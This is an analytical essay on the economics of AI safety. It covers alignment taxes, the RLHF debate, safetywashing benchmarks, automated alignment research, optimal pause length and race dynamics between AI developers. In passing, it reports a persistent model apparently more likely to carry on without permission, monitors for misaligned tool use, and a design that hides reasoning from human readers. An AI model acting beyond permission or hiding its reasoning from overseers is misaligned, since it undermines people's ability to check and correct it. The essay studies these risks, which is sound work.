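Small doubts about s also compound. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, each generation of AI helps to align the next. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of going right, the chance that ten steps in a row all go right is 60 per cent. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, it is 35 per cent.

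### What it costs to use a safe method

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Rai's report on the shelved model that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to Mint, the trade-off was between persistence and restraint. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to slack off when a task became difficult, which customers want in a model that works with little supervision. But a persistent model is also more likely to carry on without permission. Making it stop and ask more often would be an alignment tax that customers would notice.

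Some alignment taxes fall on the company instead. OpenAI runs monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for customers, and says the computing cost is significant.

Fixing familiar failures may take fairly little data and sacrifice little capability. Chen and colleagues' methods left the capabilities they measured largely intact, and 2,400 training examples is very few compared with the roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, ranked by people or other models, that one published method used to train an open model. But their capability checks would not have detected a loss of persistence, which is what OpenAI was reluctant to give up.

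Developers can also undermine a safety method by changing how they build models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which the model passes information through the same layers several times. This allows more of the reasoning to happen in internal calculations that people can't read. The safety experts who objected were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. A company that acted alone to keep its models readable would give up the savings from the more efficient design, while its rivals would keep them. There are no good public figures for the size of those savings,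 so it is hard to judge how many companies would give them up.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

People have argued for years about the last term in the formula, h × m, mostly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people compare pairs of a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on the technique at OpenAI, wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a rule.

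Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made language models far easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year the company used the technique in ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money and talent into AI. Critics concluded that work meant to make AI safer had helped start the AI race.

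Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He never expected the simple version to be enough for very powerful systems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of actions they don't understand. But he thought researchers had to get the basic technique working before they could study the harder versions, in which AI systems help people judge.

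He also thought the technique had done little to speed AI up. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, he argued, and other companies would soon have turned to human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to make AI more powerful, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small. If everyone had avoided the technique, he argued, people would have underestimated their models for longer and then made faster progress once they noticed. A buildup of unused potential that allows such a sudden jump is called an overhang.

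The forum user habryka, who also worried that campaigns for delay would backfire, disagreed about imitation. He replied that writing enough good example conversations would have taken much more work, and that it would have been harder to stop the model from saying offensive or controversial things, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. If he is right, ChatGPT or something like it would have arrived later without the safety researchers' work.

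Neither of them could observe what would have happened otherwise. The commercial value of the technique is clear, but m depends on how soon somebody else would have developed it, which could be a few months or a couple of years. Even a short acceleration takes away a lot of research. In a field of 300 alignment researchers with three years to go, and with the same diminishing returns as before (k = 0.5), losing one month removes as much research as 17 average researchers would add over the whole period. The early work on human feedback may well have been worth more than that to the field. But if Christiano is right that the simple version won't be enough, the benefit has to come mainly from later research that the early work made possible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) goes further and describes a consensus that the simple version will not work for AI systems able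 to do every economically valuable task.

Christiano defended some work on human feedback as alignment research, but he thought a project should address a real alignment problem and that people should stop treating every improvement in the technique as progress on safety.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers can mistake progress in capability for progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often common benchmarks could lead to this mistake. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on a dozen general tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then measured how closely results on each safety benchmark followed the capability scores, with higher safety numbers always meaning safer behaviour.

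| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
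| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 68 per cent on average, so the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from ordinary capability tests. A company could improve its score on any of those four benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety research.

These correlations don't show that safety research speeds up AI. They compare finished models, and the models that score well on TruthfulQA may do so because they know more, even if nobody worked on truthfulness. The correlations matter more for estimating f, because they make a rising safety score weak evidence that safety researchers achieved anything. A drop in sycophancy is better evidence, since sycophancy got worse as models became more capable and reducing it probably took deliberate work.

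Ren and colleagues studied models that are now very old for this field, and their study would be worth repeating on current ones. But later results fit the same uneven pattern. Astra was more capable than its predecessor and received fewer flags for misbehaviour, but it was harder to monitor. Chen and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing each model with itself before and after training. However, their capability check rejects only methods that make the model less capable, so it guards against an alignment tax without measuring capability spillover.

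The automated research system could also be a source of spillover. It searches for training methods that raise a set of scores, and Anthropic has released it for others to use. Little in its basic design seems specific to safety, so someone could probably replace the deception benchmarks with mathematics problems. But as Christiano argued about human feedback, companies already have strong reasons to build such tools themselves, so the release may have made little difference.

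### If AI systems soon do most of the research

Automation could make today's alignment research look insignificant. Suppose 600 people work for two years, which is 1,200 person-years, and AI systems then do the work of 100,000 people for six months, which is another 50,000. The humans' share of the total is about 2 per cent. Human guidance also added little in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, where 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. On this view, a researcher today should either try to gain time for the automated work or do something else.

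The case for working now is that the automated research may depend on it. People have to decide whether they can trust the first AI systems that do alignment research, and those systems then help to judge their successors. If there is a chance q that the automated research is sound, the expected total in the example is 1,200 + q × 50,000 person-years. Raising q by one percentage point adds 500, as much as all 600 people produce in ten months. (This counts unsound research as worthless. If it persuaded a company to deploy a misaligned model, it would be much worse than worthless.)

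The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the sycophancy gap, down from about 29 per cent, although the researchers ran each version only once. Even the agents that weren't given a human's starting idea had read the same survey. All the agents also needed benchmarks, which the study took from existing research. When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods didn't generalise.

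Automation may help alignment research less than it helps capability research. Many of the ten failures show up in short tests, so an agent can try hundreds of fixes. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each attempted fix would then take much longer to check. Capability researchers can usually measure success more easily. If their work speeds up tenfold and alignment research only threefold, alignment falls further behind.

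Both answers seem partly right, depending on the project. Working on another small reduction in sycophancy is probably poor value, because an agent will soon find it for a few hundred dollars. Building a test for a failure that nobody can yet measure could be much more valuable, because without it the agents would have no measure to improve. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of finished human research projects to see whether they reach the right conclusions. They also want researchers to test ways for non-experts to supervise work that only experts can check, as practice for supervising systems that no human can match.

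### What economists would spend

The economist Charles Jones compared the danger from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In effect, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones argued that spending on a similar scale could be justified. Economists often value preventing one American death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

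Growiec and Prettner reached a similar conclusion by asking what a benevolent planner would do on behalf of all humanity. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to build the most powerful AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would accept the remaining risk only if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve life at any given moment, so that enormous growth can outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay heavily for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that there is an "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety and alignment research.

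Actual spending is small by comparison, though reliable totals are hard to find. If each of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, the total is $300 million. The cost per person is a guess, but one per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, a thousand times as much.

But willingness to pay measures how much people value removing a risk, even if no one knows how to remove it. A patient might be willing to pay $100,000 for a cure that doesn't exist. The case for more spending also needs an estimate of how much each extra dollar lowers the risk, which f, s, a and the spillover term are supposed to capture.

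The required effect is tiny. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $300 billion would be well spent if it lowered the risk of everyone's death by one chance in 11,000. Alignment research could plausibly do that. A thousandfold increase could less plausibly do it quickly, because nobody can hire 600,000 competent safety researchers in a year. Automated agents may ease that limit, since money can buy more of them at once, but they would still need good tests and people able to judge their work. If s is very low or the spillover is large, the extra money could raise the risk.

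These valuations also can't show how to divide money between alignment research and delay, because a fall in risk is worth the same whichever produces it. Growiec and Prettner use their valuation to call for more safety research, but their planner is choosing delay when it declines to build the technology because some risk remains.

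## Estimating what extra time buys and costs

A month of delay gives safety researchers another month to work, but it also exposes people to existing dangers for that month. Delay lowers the total risk only if the research removes more danger than the waiting adds. Both can be measured as a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

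Hazards add up over time. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11 per cent, because the catastrophe can happen only once. In general, a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75 per cent risk therefore corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, such as sharing the world with an AI model that might escape its developer's control. Step risk comes with each advance, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. If developers take twice as long over the same series of advances, they double the state risk but don't change the step risk. On this accounting, any benefit of going slowly has to come from what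 people do with the extra time.

### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a test for a short pause after which development resumes at its old pace. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the fraction of it that a month of safety work removes, and w the hazard of a month's waiting. The pause lowers the risk if

m × A > w

Suppose the risk ahead is 75 per cent, so the hazard A is 1.386, and safety work halves it every 12 months. One month of work then reduces A by about 5.6 per cent, to 1.308. If waiting adds a hazard of 0.02 a month, the total is 1.328, which is a risk of about 73.5 per cent, one and a half percentage points lower than without the extra month.

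The gain from waiting disappears if the hazard of catastrophe is about 0.08 a month, or roughly a 60 per cent chance over a year. At lower hazards, some delay helps, but only up to a limit.

| Delay | Hazard still ahead | Hazard while waiting | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 month | 1.308 | 0.02 | 73.5% |
| 12 months | 0.693 | 0.24 | 60.7% |
| 24 months | 0.347 | 0.48 | 56.2% |
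| 36 months | 0.173 | 0.72 | 59.1% |

Two years is the best delay in this example. By then, so little hazard remains that another month of research removes only 0.02 of it, which equals the downside of waiting that month.

The table assumes that safety research does not reduce the waiting hazard. In Gan's model, research makes the existing AI system safer by the same proportion as later ones, so a pause that is worthwhile at the start stays worthwhile however long it lasts. Gan's assumption seems reasonable if the waiting hazard comes from models already in use, but much less so if it comes from a possible war or an engineered pandemic, which alignment research hardly affects.

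People who think AI is less dangerous get a different answer from the same formula. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. That implies a hazard ahead of only 0.288, of which a month of equally productive research removes 0.016. If the waiting hazard, w, is 0.02, the delay would slightly increase the risk. But someone who thinks future models are fairly safe should probably think the same of current ones, and lower w as well.

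A waiting hazard of 0.02 a month is high, since it amounts to a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe per year. Gan's own scenario starts at 0.00235 a month, or about 3 per cent a year, and a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. On those figures, an early month of delay clearly lowers total risk. A pause starts to add risk about 16 months into the 18-month scenario, when the existing model is already dangerous and little hazard lies ahead.

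The 8.3 per cent is derived from a judgement, not a measurement. The AI Futures Project judged that AI development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a system of outside assessors and government risk caps could cut this to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the 40 per cent. Because the model assumes this benefit, it can't be evidence that a year's pause would help so much. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

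### A year's delay against other dangers

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) expected much slower progress. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the alignment problem would take around 50 years to solve.

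An aligned superintelligence might also protect people from other disasters, so postponing it leaves them exposed to those disasters for longer. McAleese's rule is that delay is worthwhile only while these other existential risks rise by less than AI risk falls. His estimates of those other risks come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

| Source of danger | Ord's estimate per century | Added by one year's wait (percentage points) |
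|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| All state risks, including nuclear war and climate change | about 0.3% | 0.003 |
| New technologies other than AI, such as engineered viruses | about 8% | 0.08, if spread evenly |

A year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of state risks adds. McAleese thought that if state risks were the only concern, people could wait a thousand years without much harm. New technologies are a more serious reason to hurry. If their risk is spread evenly over the century, each year adds about a twelfth of what the year of alignment research removes. If most of it falls within one decade, perhaps when almost anybody can make a deadly virus, each year of that decade adds around 0.8 points, and the research removes only slightly more than that.

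(Some of these technologies depend on AI. If AI models are what let people design such a virus, slowing AI postpones that danger too.)

McAleese admitted that his inputs were very uncertain. He reasoned that the risk with no alignment work might be 90 per cent, took Ord's 10 per cent as the risk after a century of serious effort, and chose a number in between. The one-point annual improvement is also a guess. He considered an estimate within a factor of ten good enough because existential risks differ from one another by several orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence when comparing AI with asteroids. But if a year of research lowers AI risk by only 0.1 points, the reduction is about the same size as the 0.08 points from new technologies, and it becomes unclear whether delay is worthwhile.

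McAleese estimates that a year of delay lowers the risk by one point, while Gan estimates 35 points. The estimates differ partly because McAleese averages over decades, whereas Gan considers a year when AI systems can already do most software engineering. Anyone who argues for or against delay still has to choose a number somewhere in this range, with little evidence to guide them.

### Whether faster progress can be safer

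Stopping technological growth is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue from this that growth can lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. Growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes people richer, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. An earlier version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) accepts that acceleration may increase the risk per year in the short run, but argues that it can still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

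That argument works best for state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper saying that, for step risk, running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. Speed increases that risk only if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace, for instance because people who run many experiments at once supervise each one less carefully.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose society has ten risky advances to make. Making r of them a year creates a step hazard of 0.001 × r² a year, and society also faces a state hazard of 0.02 a year until all ten are done.

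| Advances per year | Years needed | Step hazard | State hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The safest pace is about four and a half advances a year. Both a crawl and a sprint are more dangerous.

The growth models are a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but they are much less informative about postponing one technology by a year or two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse technology as a whole, whereas most proposals for delay would slow frontier AI and let safety research, medicine and the rest of the economy continue. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, a commenter raised the writer Wei Dai's argument that slower growth gives safe AI time to catch up, because it is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort.

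### The people who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

In his simplest calculation, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. With a chance x that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if

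(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. The threshold depends on extreme life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

This compares building it now with never building it. When Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, he often finds that people should wait. How long they should wait depends on the initial risk, how fast safety work reduces it, and whether people discount the future, meaning they care less about a year of life the further away it is.

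| Yearly fall in AI risk | 20% risk, no discounting | 20% risk, 3% discounting | 50% risk, no discounting | 50% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

(The yearly falls are proportions of the remaining risk, so 10 per cent takes a 20 per cent risk to 18.)

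Without discounting, the longest waits in the table come from moderate progress on safety, because very fast progress soon finishes the work and very slow progress makes waiting achieve little. Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. It can also shorten the wait if superintelligence would make life much better, since people who discount the future want the better life sooner. If life became twice as good and the discount rate were 3 per cent, the 2.6-year wait in the second row would disappear.

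*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes versions of its model in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause before wide release is then about four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best length of pause depends on their results. Testing shortened the average wait in four of eight scenarios and lengthened it in the other four.

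One simplification in the model makes waiting look worse than it is. To represent 40 remaining years of life, the model has one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Putting the real death rate into the same formula turns the 8.1-month wait in the table into about 11 years. That is too long, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but a wait of several years is more realistic than one of eight months.

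Bostrom's paper annoyed some people who work on AI risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent. A commenter in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion on the forum LessWrong expected people to cite it for a vague sense that faster is better, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. He also writes in the paper that it supports no particular policy. Much of the paper recommends waiting, so calling it a case for full speed overstates its position, though Bostrom does favour moving quickly until the system exists.

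### Existing people and future generations

A person who also counts future generations will usually accept a much longer delay. Extinction would end all present lives and prevent all future ones, while a year's delay hardly shortens a future that might last millions of years. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, concluding that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

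The figures above give a rough idea of how far apart the two views are.

| Who counts | Main cost of a year's delay | Fall in AI extinction risk that justifies it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Up to 62 million deaths that AI might have prevented | About 0.76 |
| Future generations too | A year's exposure to other existential risks | About 0.08 |

McAleese's figure of one point a year passes both tests, the first only narrowly. If a year of safety work lowered the risk by 0.3 points, people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the delay.

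The first threshold is based on the assumption that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, which favors those who want to move fast. Treatments would take time to reach people, so waiting would probably lead to fewer deaths than this assumption implies.

The gap between what is best for existing people and what is best for future generations widens as the risk falls. In one of Bostrom's fuller models, the initial risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best plan for existing people is to launch after 8.4 years, when the risk is still about 21 per cent. Another year would remove two more points. Someone who counts future generations, and who puts the other risks of a year's delay at 0.08 points, would keep waiting. If the risk kept falling by 10 per cent a year, they would wait roughly another 30 years, by which time many people now alive would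 be dead.

Existing people also disagree about when to launch. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Old people may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel.

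*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) set out an earlier version of the trade-off for humanity as a whole. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard lowers the chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent, even for humanity. Selfish developers should accept more risk. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore not lower the total risk, since they could respond by launching sooner.

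### Objections to pausing

All these calculations assume that people can stop AI development cleanly and restart it when they choose, which critics doubt. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised two of the objections below in response to Grace's 2022 essay, and the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI in September 2023. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists most of the same worries and several more.

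**Overhang.** Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, and Shah thought the jump afterwards would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause, a developer that resumes spending half its computing power on capability research would need only about 11 months to make progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause. The pause would therefore delay the most dangerous system by only five months, and people would have less time to study each model along the way. McAleese added that cheaper hardware lets more organisations build such a system, including small ones that can't afford safety staff.

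The damage depends on what happens when the pause ends. Regulators could require developers to resume at the old pace. In Gan's scenario this would take only an eighth of their computing power, leaving plenty for safety research. Governments could also slow the growth in hardware, as McAleese suggested. Without either measure, everybody could rush ahead when the pause expires, so a pause with no plan for its ending may well be worse than a permanent speed limit.

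Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that alignment researchers need to try their methods on increasingly capable models, and that a pause would deprive them of this feedback. In terms of the value-of-a-month test, she is claiming that m is small. If research on today's models halves the hazard only every ten years, a month of it removes 0.008 from a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which is less than the waiting hazard of 0.02.

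Her argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. During a pause on building stronger models, researchers can still study the ones they have, and those now misbehave in ways worth studying, which is why Amodei changed his mind about the value of extra time. But researchers will eventually learn most of what they can from a given model. That is a reason to avoid a long halt at one level of capability and to choose carefully the stage at which to pause.

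**Careless developers gain ground.** Shah expected restrictions to fall mostly on developers who take safety seriously. The public might demand limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence, but not on those that deny the danger and claim to make just tools. Bostrom adds that work could move to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes if the pause exempts national security.

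A pause by a careful developer does harm if it makes a careless competitor sufficiently more likely to finish first. To take invented numbers, suppose the careful developer's system carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and the careless one's 80 per cent, and the careless developer has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 52 per cent. If the careful developer pauses and halves its own risk to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls unless the careless developer's chance of finishing first rises above 53 per cent. In this example, the pause still reduces risk if the careful developer loses some ground, but not if it drops out of the race. The objection is also weaker if the rules depend on what a company's models can do or how much computing power it uses, since a company can't escape those rules by calling its product a tool.

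**Coercion.** Governments might need powers to enforce a pause everywhere that they might then keep after it ends. Bostrom worries that a strong control apparatus could push the future toward totalitarianism. Enforcement would require more surveillance over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would let smaller groups build dangerous systems in places that are harder to inspect.

Grace replied to a version of this in 2022. People can coordinate because each of them separately sees that something is a bad idea, without the central treaty that coordination often brings to mind, which everyone secretly wants to break. Any government should dislike losing power to an AI system whose goals it can't check, so similar rules could appear in many countries without a world authority. Bostrom himself describes a modest arrangement in which the United States and China suspend their largest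 training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. This wouldn't require policing people's homes. But the pause would be short, and the reply is much less convincing for one that lasts for decades.

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a worldwide pause could become indefinite. Bostrom shares this worry and thinks the danger is greatest if a mass movement against AI brings about the pause, because politicians might then find it hard to allow AI development again. One of Grace's own examples supports the objection, since the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted about three decades.

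This cost matters on either ethical view. Existing people would lose their chance of a much longer life. Future generations would still face every other existential risk without a superintelligence to help them, and might never get the benefits it could have brought. Supporters of a pause can answer by giving it an expiry date, so that it ends unless governments act to extend it. Investors and patients would also press for AI's return. A single company that gives up its lead by slowing down hardly faces this problem.

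## Whether rivals will slow down too

A developer that slows down alone makes its own models less dangerous, but it may lose the market to rivals whose models are no safer. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI prepared for this in 2025 by changing its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The value of seeking delay therefore depends heavily on whether one developer's restraint leads others to slow down or just lets them get ahead.

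### Why both sides may race

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins nine times out of ten. Each developer that races also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize for both. The table gives their average winnings, with the row developer's first. All the figures are invented.

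| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **Developer races** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

A developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 72 instead of 50 if the rival slows down, and 32 instead of 8 if the rival races. So both race and score 32, although each would score 50 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a developer can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still race.

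If each racer's chance of causing a disaster is 50 per cent, the game changes.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 50, 50 | 5, 45 |
| **Developer races** | 45, 5 | 12.5, 12.5 |

Now each developer does best by copying the other, as in Grace's version of the race. Economists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither side could gain by changing only its own. Here both developers slowing and both racing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Both racing is the only equilibrium if the risk per racer is below about 44 per cent, and both slowing is the only one if the risk is above 80 per cent. If the developers also counted the disaster itself as a loss of 100, those thresholds would fall to 21 and 27 per cent.

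The incentive to slow down depends heavily on whether a disaster hits both sides. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. A careful developer would then win the prize whenever its reckless rival had a disaster. At a 50 per cent risk, slowing down against a racer would bring an average payoff of 55, compared with 5 if the disaster hit both sides.

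*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter, however large the catastrophe would be. Something similar happens in the example if a second racer adds nothing to the risk. A developer whose rival is racing then faces the same danger whether or not it races too, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

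*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the choice to race. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. The first argument is strong if the second table is right, because a developer can then lose a good outcome by racing first. It has no force in the first table, where the rival races anyway.

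### Cutting safety to finish first

Developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models that choice with n teams. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

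A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

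s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

When two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. The table gives results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for other cases with e = 1.

| Weight of skill (μ) | Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's skill | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
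| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The risk falls as skill becomes more important, and extra teams usually raise it. The exception is in the fourth column, where five teams are safer than two when μ is 10. This happens because only weak teams take risks when each team knows only its own skill, and the most skilled of five teams is rarely weak.

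These races are more dangerous when every team knows the others' skill, because the strongest team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. If enmity (e) is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because more caution would let the second team win. Lower enmity reduces the risk. For two teams with μ = 1 and full knowledge of each other, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent when e is 1 and 42 per cent when e is 0.5.

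In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race, and players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game is only modest evidence about companies, but the result suggests that opening a large lead could make the developer in second place more reckless.

### Speed and safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

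When there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms race to reach artificial general intelligence even though its expected value to them is negative. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can reduce risk when there are few competitors, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, but they increase it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in a market with few firms, which weakens the case for such limits as a general remedy.

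Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to doing so, but the response may be small. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that each spend half their computing power on capability research, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that imposed the same cut on all three would reduce the risk to 6 per cent.

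Rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model of a race between three laboratories, when one slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

A laboratory acting alone delays less than a common rule would require because of what it counts when it weighs a delay. Under a common rule, another month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A racing laboratory would wait the extra month only for a reduction of about 0.083.

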